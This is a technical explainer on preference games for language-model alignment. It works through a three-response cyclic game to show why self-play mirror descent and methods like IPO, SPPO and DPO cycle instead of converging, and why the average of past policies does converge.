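# Last-iterate convergence and regularization in two-player preference games

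## What is a preference game, and what does it mean to solve one?

Preference fine-tuning is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model toward responses that people prefer. They use many comparisons in which a judge, either a person or another model, compares two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses these choices to give each response a single score, then trains the model to produce high-scoring responses.

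A preference game compares responses with each other instead of scoring each one. Each of its two players picks a policy, which is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt (or the language model that defines that distribution). Each policy produces a response, and a player's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response to the other player's. Solving the game means finding a policy that no other policy beats more than half of the time. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) called such a policy a "von Neumann winner" in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, which was motivated by search engines and recommender systems. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) brought the idea to language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* and used the standard game theory term, Nash equilibrium.

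Every preference game has such a policy, but it is harder to say whether training finds it. The answer often differs between the final model and an average of all the models produced during training. A few definitions and one small game that can be solved by hand show why.

### Win rates, and why the value is one half

Write P(y ≻ y′ | x) for the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′ as an answer to prompt x. The judge always picks one of the two, so P(y ≻ y′ | x) + P(y′ ≻ y | x) = 1, and a response against itself stands at 1/2. The prompt x can drop out of the notation for now. The win rate of a policy π over a policy π′ is the average over the responses they produce:

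P(π ≻ π′) = Σ π(y) π′(y′) P(y ≻ y′), with the sum over all pairs y, y′.

The game is constant-sum, because the two players' payoffs always add up to one, and symmetric, because both choose from the same responses. If the first player has to announce a policy before the second one chooses, the second can copy it. A policy wins exactly half the time against its own copy, so the first player can't guarantee more than 1/2. If the second player has to announce instead, the first can copy and get at least 1/2. By von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the first player's best guaranteed payoff is the same in both cases once players may randomize, so it must be exactly 1/2. This is the value of the game, and some policy π⋆ attains it, so that P(π⋆ ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 for every rival π.

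If both players use π⋆, neither gains by switching, so (π⋆, π⋆) is a Nash equilibrium. Because the game is symmetric, the single policy π⋆ is enough to specify this equilibrium.

### A game with three responses

In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) tested training algorithms on a game with three responses, a, b and c. This game will serve as the running example. Each entry in its table is the probability that the response on the left beats the one at the top.

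| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| **b** | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **c** | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

So b beats a, c beats b, and a beats c. A policy that always gives the same response loses badly to one of the others, and any equilibrium has to mix. To find the mixture, look for probabilities (p, q, r) on a, b and c that leave an opponent nothing to gain from any response. It is easier to subtract 1/2 from every entry and ask that each response come out at zero against the mixture:

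- for a: −0.4q + 0.3r = 0, so q = ¾r
- for b: 0.4p − 0.4r = 0, so p = r
- for c: −0.3p + 0.4q = 0, which agrees with the other two.

The probabilities are in the ratio 4 : 3 : 4 and must add up to one, so the equilibrium is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). The win rate of a against it is (0.5·4 + 0.1·3 + 0.8·4)/11 = 5.5/11, exactly one half, and the same calculation gives one half for b and c. A rival that mixes responses gets an average of these win rates, which is also one half. This policy is the only solution to the equations and the game's only equilibrium.

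The equilibrium policy here wins 50% of comparisons against any rival. Always answering c wins 90% against a rival that always answers b, but only 20% against one that always answers a.

### Why not a single score?

RLHF usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has a score r(y) and P(y ≻ y′) = e^r(y) / (e^r(y) + e^r(y′)). Under this model, the log-odds of a comparison, log(P/(1 − P)), equal the difference between the two scores. These differences sum to zero around any cycle, and *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that scores reproduce the probabilities if and only if the log-odds also sum to zero around every cycle. In the running example, the log-odds sum to log 9 + log 9 + log 4, or about 5.8. Scores that match the first two comparisons would predict that c beats a about 99% of the time, but the true probability is 20%.

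A developer can still fit scores to these preferences. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit puts b at 0, c at about 0.13 and a at about −0.13. A model that maximizes this score always answers c, which loses to a 80% of the time. The fit also depends on how often each response appears in the data. Munos and colleagues proved that the best Bradley–Terry fit reproduces each response's average win rate against the policy that generated the data. If that policy produced a, b and c with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, a would have the highest average win rate, 0.70, and the highest score.

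Other kinds of score have the same problem. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when no two responses tie, some score ranks every pair the way the majority does if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Cycles can arise even when each person ranks the responses consistently. If one third of the population ranks the responses c, b, a from best to worst, another third b, a, c and the last third a, c, b, then two thirds prefer b to a, two thirds prefer c to b, and two thirds prefer a to c.

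The running example, a stress test for algorithms, is more extreme than any such population could produce. A person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three claims "b beats a", "c beats b" and "a beats c", so the three probabilities can add up to at most 2. In the example they add up to 2.6, which is possible only if some judges contradict themselves.

Automated judges sometimes contradict themselves. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had language models compare the responses of three other models, instruction by instruction. GPT-4-Turbo gave cyclic verdicts on about 4 to 8% of instructions and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo on 21 to 23%. They found no cycles when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions to compare 20 models. Both judges are old, and the weaker one did much worse, so stronger ones may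 well contradict themselves less. Human votes can also break the Bradley–Terry condition, in a milder way. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that if people look more carefully at some pairs than at others, the log-odds around a cycle generally no longer sum to zero. This can happen even when the majority picks the better response in every pair.

Majority cycles are possible, but they occurred in a minority of cases for the automated judges, and the game is simpler without them. Liu, Long and colleagues also showed that if one response beats every other, always giving that response is the only equilibrium. This holds even if the remaining responses form a cycle.

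### Measuring the distance to a solution

Researchers track progress with two quantities. The duality gap is how much the best possible opponents could gain against a policy, added up over the two seats in the game. By symmetry, as Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, write it, this comes to

gap(π) = 2 · (max over y of P(y ≻ π) − 1/2),

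and it is zero only at an equilibrium. Checking single responses is enough, because a mixture never does better than its best ingredient. Take the policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), which is where the COMAL experiments start. Against it a wins 39% of comparisons, b 46% and c 64%, so the gap is 2 · 0.14 = 0.28. Always answering a has a gap of 0.8, and the uniform policy has one of only 0.07.

The other quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are:

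KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)).

It is zero only when p and q are identical, and infinite if p gives positive probability to a response that q never produces. It isn't symmetric. It is 0.122 from the equilibrium to the starting policy and 0.126 in the other direction.

Many proofs bound KL(π⋆‖π), the divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy. This also bounds the gap, because an inequality from Chen and colleagues implies that the gap is at most √(2 · KL(π⋆‖π)). The square root matters when comparing theorems, since a divergence that shrinks like 1/T only guarantees a gap that shrinks like 1/√T.

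Nobody can compute the gap for a real language model, because that would require searching all possible responses to find the best opponent. Experimenters instead measure win rates against a few other policies, and a policy can beat all of them and still be far from equilibrium.

### The basic update

The algorithm behind most of this research is mirror descent. At step t the policy πₜ plays against itself, and the next policy is the one that does best against πₜ while paying for any movement away from it:

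πₜ₊₁ = argmax over π of [ η · P(π ≻ πₜ) − KL(π‖πₜ) ].

The step size η sets how cheap movement is. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, with a multiplier that keeps the probabilities summing to one, gives log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) = η · P(y ≻ πₜ) + constant. Exponentiating turns this into the multiplicative-weights form:

πₜ₊₁(y) = πₜ(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ)) / Zₜ,

where Zₜ is the total that makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses that currently win more gain share at the expense of the others. RLHF with a KL penalty solves the same kind of problem, with a fixed score in place of the win rate. In the game the win rates shift each time the policy does, and that is where the trouble starts.

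Starting from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) with η = 1, one step multiplies the three probabilities by e^0.39, e^0.46 and e^0.64. Normalizing gives a new policy of about (0.178, 0.478, 0.343). The duality gap falls slightly, from 0.280 to 0.276, but the probability of a moves further below its equilibrium value of 0.364, and the divergence from the equilibrium rises from 0.122 to 0.127. This is an early sign of the cycling that occurs in plain self-play.

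The update leaves an equilibrium unchanged, since every response in the mixture has the same win rate there. It also leaves unchanged any policy that always gives one response, even if it isn't an equilibrium, because multiplying a zero probability leaves it at zero. Proofs therefore start from a policy that gives every response a positive probability.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that two players who start from the same policy and use the same update face mirror-image problems at every step, and so remain identical. One copy of the model is therefore enough to represent both players.

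### Last iterate, average iterate and speed

The last iterate is the policy at the final training step T. The average iterate, (π₁ + … + π_T)/T, is the uniform mixture of all the policies held during training. Each prompt is answered by one of the T policies, picked at random. Swamy and colleagues' guarantee for self-play applies to this mixture.

The difference matters because a developer deploys one model. Serving the mixture would mean keeping every past model available. In the COMAL paper, Liu and colleagues call this highly compute-inefficient and say that, as far as they knew, no one had done it.

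Theorems also differ in how fast the gap closes. The table shows how many steps each common rate needs, using made-up constants. The gap is exactly 1/√T or 1/T in the top two rows. In the bottom row, it starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% at every step.

| Rate | Steps to a gap of 0.01 | Steps to a gap of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1/T | 100 | 1,000 |
| linear | 44 | 66 |

Linear convergence, a confusing name for exponential decay, means that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. The factor depends on the game, and it can be so close to one that a linear rate is slower than a 1/T rate for any number of steps a developer could realistically run.

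### Many prompts, many equilibria, one table

Each prompt is a separate game with its own responses and win rates, and the overall win rate is the average across prompts. If a policy can choose its distribution for each prompt independently, it solves the overall game exactly when it solves every prompt that can occur. Otherwise, a rival could copy the policy on every other prompt and beat it on an unsolved one. This is why papers prove their theorems for a single prompt. Dudík and colleagues also treated the case where the learner has to choose from a restricted set of policies. They regard each policy as a single move in one large game, and the solution is a random choice among policies.

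As Brandl (2016) notes in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, a game has either exactly one equilibrium or infinitely many, because any mixture of two equilibria is also an equilibrium. It is less clear which case is normal. Chen and colleagues write that preference games typically have infinitely many, while Brandl showed that a game with payoffs drawn from a continuous random distribution almost surely has exactly one. Language is probably closer to the first case, since it is full of near-duplicates. If we add to the running example a paraphrase of *a* that people like exactly as much, every way of splitting *a*'s 4/11 probability between the two versions is an equilibrium.

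Some of the proofs assume a full-support equilibrium, one that gives every available response positive probability. Brandl also shows that if reversing the direction of preferences leaves the distribution of random games unchanged (the exact symmetry condition is somewhat more detailed), a game with an odd number n of responses has such an equilibrium with probability 2^−(n−1). That is one in four for three responses and about one in a thousand for eleven. With an even number, the probability is zero.

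Most proofs also assume a tabular policy, which has a separate free parameter for every prompt and response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments a model works with) and responses 100 tokens long, a single prompt has around 10^470 possible responses, so no one could store the table. A neural network has far fewer parameters and shares them across responses, so raising the probability of one response shifts the probabilities of others. A tabular policy can take the multiplicative-weights step exactly, but gradient training only approximates that step for a language model.

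## Why does plain self-play circle the equilibrium instead of settling?

The first mirror descent step on the running example moved the policy away from the equilibrium, raising the divergence KL(π⋆‖π) from 0.122 to 0.127. When the equilibrium gives every response positive probability, no step can reduce this divergence, whatever the starting policy or step size. Infinitely small steps would keep it constant, and each step of finite size increases it slightly.

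### Very small steps trace a closed orbit

Let η shrink toward zero, and measure time so that a step of size η takes η units of it. The multiplicative-weights update then becomes a differential equation:

dπ(y)/dt = π(y) · (P(y ≻ π) − 1/2).

Each response's probability grows or shrinks in proportion to its margin, which is its win rate against the current policy minus one half. Biologists use the same equation, called replicator dynamics, to model natural selection.

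In KL(π⋆‖π) = Σ π⋆(y) log(π⋆(y)/π(y)), only the terms log π(y) change over time, and each changes at a rate equal to that response's margin. So

d/dt KL(π⋆‖π) = −Σ π⋆(y) (P(y ≻ π) − 1/2) = 1/2 − P(π⋆ ≻ π).

The policy therefore approaches the equilibrium π⋆ only while π⋆ beats it. Every response in the equilibrium mixture ties with π⋆. If π⋆ has full support, the mixture includes every response, so every policy ties with π⋆. The right-hand side is then zero, and the divergence stays constant.

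With three responses, the policies at a given divergence from π⋆ form a closed loop around it. The only resting point inside the triangle of policies is π⋆, so the policy keeps going around the loop. In the running example it moves from mostly b to mostly c, then to mostly a, then back to b, always toward the response that beats the current favorite. Close to the equilibrium, the motion is almost a pure rotation at about 0.209 radians per unit of time. A lap there takes 2π/0.209, or about 30 units of time, which is about 30 steps at η = 1.

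With more than three responses, the path need not close up exactly. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that if a two-player zero-sum game has a full-support equilibrium, then from almost every starting point the continuous-time path still returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. This property is called Poincaré recurrence.

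The proof uses the logarithms of probability ratios between responses as coordinates, instead of the probabilities. Motion in these coordinates preserves volume, so a small ball of starting points cannot shrink to a single point, as it would if the paths converged. The paths also stay bounded because of a conserved quantity, which for multiplicative weights is the KL divergence up to a constant. Poincaré proved in 1890 that motion with both properties must be recurrent.

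The theorem covers almost every pair of starting policies. It leaves out self-play, where one model plays both sides, because pairs of identical policies are a negligible share of all pairs. The argument also applies to self-play, because the self-play equation for a preference game preserves volume in these coordinates too, and the divergence is still constant.

"Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning", by Mertikopoulos and colleagues, shows that play cycles whichever regularizer each player uses. The regularizer here is the term that turns accumulated payoffs into a smooth choice of policy, such as the KL(π‖πₜ) term in mirror descent. A penalty toward a fixed reference model is different because it changes the payoffs themselves.

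*Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) shows that continuous-time learning in zero-sum games follows the same kind of equations as a frictionless mechanical system. In the paper's simplest example, one player's strategy corresponds to the position of a mass on a spring and the other player's to its momentum. The distance to the equilibrium corresponds to the energy, which stays constant without friction, so the strategies never settle.

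### Real steps spiral outward

Training takes steps of a definite size. Each step multiplies π(y) by exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ)) and divides by the normalizer Zₜ, so the divergence changes by

KL(π⋆‖πₜ₊₁) − KL(π⋆‖πₜ) = log Zₜ − η · P(π⋆ ≻ πₜ) = log Zₜ − η/2,

where the last equality again uses full support. This is the logarithm of the normalizer after subtracting 1/2 from every win rate.

By Jensen's inequality, log Zₜ − η/2 is never negative. Zₜ is the average of exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ)) over responses y drawn from πₜ, and the logarithm of an average of exponentials is at least the average of the exponents. The average exponent is η · P(πₜ ≻ πₜ), which is η/2 because a policy wins half of its comparisons against itself. The difference is zero only if every response has the same win rate against πₜ. Among policies that give every response some probability, that happens only at an equilibrium.

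For the first step on the running example, with η = 1,

Z = 0.2 · e^0.39 + 0.5 · e^0.46 + 0.3 · e^0.64 ≈ 1.6564,

and log Z − 1/2 ≈ 0.00463, which takes the divergence from 0.12204 to 0.12667.

Repeating the step shows the whole lap:

| Step | a | b | c | KL(π⋆‖π) | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.122 | 0.280 |
| 6 | 0.152 | 0.262 | 0.586 | 0.154 | 0.142 |
| 12 | 0.302 | 0.091 | 0.607 | 0.182 | 0.292 |
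| 18 | 0.600 | 0.073 | 0.326 | 0.215 | 0.219 |
| 24 | 0.672 | 0.204 | 0.124 | 0.246 | 0.438 |
| 30 | 0.332 | 0.567 | 0.101 | 0.300 | 0.254 |
| 35 | 0.111 | 0.645 | 0.245 | 0.342 | 0.449 |

After 35 steps the policy leans toward b again, in roughly the same direction from the equilibrium as at the start, but the divergence has nearly tripled. The duality gap changes less regularly. It halves in the first six steps, which would suggest that training was working, but by step 12 it is above its starting value.

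For small steps, the divergence increases at each step by approximately η²/2 times the variance of the win rates under the current policy. At the start that variance is 0.0091, so the predicted increase at η = 1 is 0.00455, close to the true 0.00463. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. Halving η cuts the increase per step to about a quarter, but a lap then takes twice as many steps, so the increase per lap only halves. At η = 0.1, a lap near the equilibrium takes about 300 steps and adds about 14% to the divergence.

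Shrinking the steps during training doesn't help either, because no step reduces the distance to the equilibrium. If the steps shrink so quickly that the sum of their squares is finite, the outward drift eventually dies out and the policy keeps circling at some fixed distance. If they shrink like 1/√t, the drift continues forever.

Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that this outward movement occurs in zero-sum games in general. Earlier work had given an upper bound on how fast the divergence from equilibrium could rise. They added a lower bound and showed that play moves away from a full-support equilibrium and toward the boundary, where some response has probability zero. The result also holds when the two players use different step sizes, when the steps decrease, and for other update rules, including a version of gradient descent.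 They object to describing such learning as "converging to equilibrium", because only the average of the policies converges.

Cheung (2018) independently proved the constant-step case in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, with a short argument that the policy must approach the boundary. For any ceiling on KL(π⋆‖π), the divergence rises by at least a fixed positive amount per step while the policy is below the ceiling and at least as far from the equilibrium as it started. The policy must therefore pass every ceiling after finitely many steps, and KL(π⋆‖π) can only become very large if some response's probability becomes very small.

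Which response nearly disappears changes over time. Cheung shows that, when the full-support equilibrium is unique and the steps are small enough, at least two of the probabilities forever keep falling below any given positive level and then rising back above a fixed one. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) similarly shows that in almost all zero-sum games play will not stay within a reasonable range of the equilibrium. The paper also notes that classical rock-paper-scissors fails an assumption of one of its main theorems.

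Sampling makes this worse, because players in a real run see the results of individual comparisons, not exact win rates. According to *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021), the policies are still expected to move away from a full-support equilibrium. Once they leave a region that stays clear of the boundary of the policy space, their expected time to return to that region is infinite.

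This matters for a language model because it learns only from responses it produces. Suppose training has driven the policy to give almost nothing but a. In the exact game, b then has a 90% win rate and will eventually recover, even from a probability of one in a million. But a model that samples a handful of responses per prompt will probably never produce b, so training gets no signal that b wins. The cycle may then stall on a policy that loses nine in ten comparisons to b.

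### When self-play does settle

The equation for the rate of change also shows that plain self-play settles when one response beats every other. The equilibrium then always gives that response, so it wins more than half of its comparisons against any policy that sometimes gives another. This makes 1/2 − P(π⋆ ≻ π) negative, and the divergence falls to zero.

Self-play also converges to the winner with a finite step size η, if η is small enough. Let δ be the winner's smallest margin, so that it beats every other response with probability at least 1/2 + δ, and let q be the probability that the current policy gives any other response. In one step, the winner's log-probability increases by at least η·δ·q because of its wins and decreases by at most η²·q/2 because of the normalizer. The increase is larger whenever η is below 2δ, so the winner's probability rises at every step and converges to one.

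For instance, if we reverse one preference in the running example, so that a beats b 90% of the time instead of losing to it 90% of the time, then a beats both rivals. Its smallest margin is 0.3, and any η below 0.6 is safe. With η = 0.5, the first step from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) raises a's probability from 0.20 to 0.23, and every later step raises it further.

So self-play circles only if the preferences contain a cycle. If there are no ties and no response beats every other, then each response loses to some other one, and following the chain of winners eventually leads back to a response already visited. Self-play can still settle when there is a preference cycle if all the responses in it lose to a common winner.

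Mertikopoulos and colleagues also describe games where no equilibrium has full support. The policy drops every response that appears in no equilibrium, then keeps moving among the rest forever. If a fourth response d loses to a, b and c, self-play learns to avoid d but still cycles among the other three. They conclude that play converges only when the game has a single equilibrium that always gives one response. Exact ties are an exception. If two equally good paraphrases beat all the other responses, self-play settles on some mixture of the two.

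The share of real prompts on which self-play would cycle is unknown. The automated judges that Xu and colleagues tested gave cyclic verdicts on a minority of instructions, though they compared only three responses for each. A model can choose from far more responses, and it is much harder for one response to beat all of them than to beat two. But many of those responses are bad ones that lose to everything, and training removes them. A model could easily converge on most prompts and circle on others.

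### Training methods that take this step

Practical methods train a language model by minimizing a loss over sampled responses. The mirror descent step, or something close to it, minimizes several popular losses.

The neatest case is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023 for a fixed set of comparisons. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, restate its objective: maximize the win rate against the policy that generated the data, minus τ times the KL divergence from a reference model μ. In the iterated version, the current policy πₜ generates new data in each round and also serves as the reference. Write h(y) = log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) for the change that training makes to a response's log-probability, and η for 1/τ. Two responses come from πₜ, a judge picks the winner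 y⁺ over the loser y⁻, and the loss is the average of

(h(y⁺) − h(y⁻) − η/2)².

So the loss asks for the same gap of η/2 in every comparison, however lopsided the preference. The preference strength enters through how often each response wins. Take two responses y and y′, and let d = h(y) − h(y′) and P = P(y ≻ y′). The average loss on this pair is

P·(d − η/2)² + (1 − P)·(d + η/2)² = (d − η·(P − 1/2))² + a term without d.

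IPO is therefore a least-squares regression that fits each pair's gap to η·(P − 1/2). It can't fit every pair exactly if preferences form a cycle. In the running example with η = 1, the targets for (a, b), (b, c) and (c, a) are −0.4, −0.4 and −0.3, which add up to −1.1, but the gaps h(a) − h(b), h(b) − h(c) and h(c) − h(a) always add up to zero.

The regression has to compromise. Setting the derivative with respect to h(y) to zero, with both responses drawn from πₜ, gives

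h(y) − (average of h under πₜ) = η · (P(y ≻ πₜ) − 1/2).

Therefore h(y) equals η · P(y ≻ πₜ) plus a constant, and the new policy is πₜ(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ)) / Zₜ, which is exactly the multiplicative-weights step. (Liu and colleagues print the minimizer with a minus sign in the exponent, which must be a slip, since it would shift probability toward responses that lose.) From the usual starting policy, the three fitted gaps are −0.07, −0.18 and 0.25, which do add up to zero. Iterated IPO, solved exactly in each round, therefore spirals outward as the table shows.

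If the reference stays fixed at μ and only the data come from the current policy, the loss is the same but the outcome is different. Calandriello and colleagues call this version Online IPO and show that the policy stops changing only where π(y) is proportional to μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ). That policy is the equilibrium of a modified game that penalizes each player by τ times its KL divergence from μ. Papers often use "IPO" for both versions, so readers have to check whether the reference moves.

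In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) turn the multiplicative-weights update into a regression for each response, a method they call SPPO. Taking logarithms of the update gives log(πₜ₊₁(y)/πₜ(y)) = η · P(y ≻ πₜ) − log Zₜ. SPPO samples several responses per prompt, uses a preference model to estimate each one's win rate against the others, and fits the log-ratio to this target by least squares. Estimating Zₜ would need extra samples and many more comparisons, so they replace log Zₜ with η/2. The target becomes η · (P(y ≻ πₜ) − 1/2), which leaves a response's probability unchanged if it wins exactly half the time. They justify the constant with a model in which each comparison between two responses is equally likely to be a sure win or a sure loss.

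SPPO drops the term that pushes the policy outward, log Zₜ − η/2, but this doesn't stop the spiral. The probabilities still have to add up to one, so the fit has to lower all the log-ratios slightly. On the running example, solving the SPPO regression exactly gives (0.1784, 0.4783, 0.3433) after one step, against (0.1783, 0.4782, 0.3435) for mirror descent. The divergence rises to 0.1266 with SPPO and 0.1267 with mirror descent.

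Wu and colleagues prove that the mixture of all the policies approaches the equilibrium, which is the standard guarantee for multiplicative weights. The claim in *RSPO* (2025) that SPPO "converges to the NE" (the Nash equilibrium) is true only of this mixture. *S-SPPO* (2026) changes the training objective but still starts from SPPO's self-play scheme, which it describes as approximating the "Nash Equilibrium dynamics".

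### The three-response simulations

Liu and colleagues ran these methods on the running example from the usual starting policy. With exact win rates, mirror descent moved away from the equilibrium and kept a large duality gap. They then ran every method using only sampled verdicts from the judge, as in real training, with enough samples in each round to keep the noise small.

Iterated IPO behaved like mirror descent and cycled, as the derivation above predicts. SPPO cycled in nearly the same way. INPO, which adds a KL penalty toward a fixed reference model, settled, but not at the equilibrium.

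Iterated direct preference optimization (DPO) failed most dramatically, jumping between policies that each gave one response almost all of the time. DPO is a widely used method that assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Liu and colleagues suggest that each round makes the policy nearly deterministic, another response beats its choice in the next round's data, the policy moves to that response, and this repeats indefinitely.

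A small example shows why DPO moves so much further than IPO. Suppose the policy almost always gives b and rarely gives c, which beats b 90% of the time. One exact round of IPO raises the log-odds of c against b by η · (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.4η. One exact round of DPO raises them by η times the fitted difference in scores, or η · log 9 ≈ 2.2η. As the preference for c approaches certainty, the DPO change grows without limit, while the IPO change never exceeds η/2. This fits an earlier finding by Azar and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, that with extreme preferences DPO ends up deterministic whatever the strength of its penalty.

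Mirror descent follows a smooth spiral when η is small, but like DPO it can take large jumps when η is large. With η = 100, its first step from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) would put all but about one part in 40 million of the probability on c, and its second would put 99% on a.

The simulations confirm what the theory already established for this setting, so they provide little evidence about language models. They use one game, one starting point and three responses, with unusually extreme preferences. Play cycles more slowly when preferences are milder. If every margin in the game were five times smaller, a lap near the equilibrium would take about five times as many steps and drift outward about one-fifth as much.

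Most published training runs are also too short to show a cycle. Liu and colleagues trained language models for up to 42 iterations and remark that runs of this length were rare. They cite the INPO experiments, which stopped after at most three. If each iteration were an exact step with η = 1 on the running example, three iterations would cover less than a tenth of a cycle, and the duality gap would fall throughout.

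## Why is the average of past models not a usable answer?

Plain self-play circles the equilibrium, so the average of the policies it passes through lies inside the loop. In the run with η = 1 on the running example, that average soon does far better than the policy training has reached:

| Steps | Gap of the current policy | Gap of the average of all earlier policies |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
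| 12 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 18 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 24 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 35 | 0.45 | 0.03 |

Some version of this happens in every preference game, and the proof takes only a few lines.

### Why the average converges

The proof uses regret, which is how much more the best single response would have won over the whole run than the policies themselves did. Each policy wins exactly half of its comparisons against itself, so

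Reg(T) = max over y of Σ P(y ≻ πₜ) − T/2, with the sum over steps t = 1 to T.

Facing the average policy π̄ means facing one of the T policies at random, so the sum equals T · P(y ≻ π̄). Dividing by T and using the definition of the duality gap gives

gap(π̄) = 2 · Reg(T)/T.

So the average approaches an equilibrium whenever the algorithm is no-regret, meaning that its regret grows more slowly than T. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves the same identity for a wider class of games and traces the argument to Freund and Schapire (1999).

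It remains to bound the regret of mirror descent. The earlier calculation of how the divergence from the equilibrium changes works for any fixed rival q:

KL(q‖πₜ₊₁) − KL(q‖πₜ) = log Zₜ − η · P(q ≻ πₜ).

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so by a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) log Zₜ is at most η/2 + η²/8. Therefore

η · (P(q ≻ πₜ) − 1/2) ≤ KL(q‖πₜ) − KL(q‖πₜ₊₁) + η²/8.

When we add this up over all steps, the intermediate divergences cancel. If D is the largest possible value of KL(q‖π₁), regret is at most D/η + ηT/8. The best step size, η = √(8D/T), gives

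gap(π̄) ≤ √(2D/T).

The outward push, log Zₜ − η/2, adds at most η²/8 to the divergence at each step. That is enough to keep the last policy from converging, but it hardly affects the average when the steps are small.

For a uniform start over n responses, D = log n. With three responses, the bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 after about 22,000 steps. A language model has 10^470 or so possible responses, so D would be over 1,000. The bound also holds for a limited set of rivals, where D is their largest divergence from the starting model. Even if that divergence is at most 10, guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 takes 2,000 exact steps. For the same rivals, the bound after 42 steps, the number of iterations in the longest COMAL runs, is 0.69, which is weak because the gap never exceeds 1.

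Optimistic updates improve the rate to 1/T. The proof above allows for win rates that change arbitrarily from one step to the next, but in self-play they change only as much as the policy does. An optimistic update counts the latest win rates twice, as a forecast of the next ones. Its regret is at most

log n/η + η · Σ (largest change in any win rate)² − (1/4η) · Σ (total change in the policy)².

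The last two terms cancel if η is at most 1/2, so regret stays below a constant however long training runs. With η = 1/2, this gives Cai and colleagues' bound of 4 log n/T.

*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to language models. Its stated bound of 4√D/T should be 4D/T. For example, if one response always beats n − 1 others that tie among themselves, self-play at η = 1/2 needs about 4 log n steps to find it, and the average's gap is then close to 4 log n/T when n is large. The theorem covers the uniform mixture, but the algorithm outputs the last policy to match common practice. Zhang, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the last policy may not converge in a game without a KL penalty.

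### What SPO proves and what it trains

Swamy and colleagues made the same substitution in Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO, a different method from SPPO). They prove that when any no-regret algorithm plays against itself, the average of its policies approaches an equilibrium at a rate determined by its regret. The version of SPO they analyze returns the mixture of all its policies.

The implemented version trains a neural network with standard reinforcement learning. Each attempt at the task earns a reward equal to its win rate against a queue of recent attempts. The algorithm then returns the past policy that does best on validation data, and the theorem doesn't cover that policy.

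Picking the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) makes sense when one policy beats all others, but not when preferences form a cycle. In the running example, the divergence from the equilibrium rises at every step, so by that measure the best checkpoint is the untrained model. Ranking checkpoints by win rate doesn't help, because the ranking depends on which opponents they play.

Two of Swamy and colleagues' experiments had cyclic preferences. In the first, a small network chose among three options for 50 million steps. Its choices, averaged over the entire run, matched the equilibrium almost exactly. This confirms the theorem but doesn't show that the network was close to the equilibrium at any single step.

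In the second, they trained a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", to run to a point on a plane. The preference mostly favored an attempt if its endpoint was up to 45 degrees ahead of the other's, measured around the starting point. Over training, the ant's endpoint swept around in full circles. Swamy and colleagues reasonably present this as matching the equilibrium on average, but a saved copy of the ant would head in roughly one direction and lose to a rival whose endpoint was slightly ahead.

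The other tasks had a consistent ranking of attempts, sometimes with random errors in the judging. None of the experiments used a language model.

When one option clearly beats the rest, averaging slows convergence because the average still includes the poor early policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average then approaches the winner at a rate of about 1/T, provided that no preference among the losing options is stronger than the winner's margin. The last policy converges to the winner exponentially fast.

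### What it costs to run the mixture

Using the average of past models takes extra storage, but generating samples from it need not take more compute than with a single model. Papers on language models usually dismiss the average as too demanding in both respects. Munos and colleagues object to storing several policies and generating samples from them, and Liu and colleagues raised a similar objection.

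The average is a mixture over whole responses, so one randomly drawn checkpoint can write each response in full. Each token then takes one forward pass (one run of the network), as with a single model. The developer has to draw again for every response, because keeping one checkpoint means deploying a single policy that rivals can beat.

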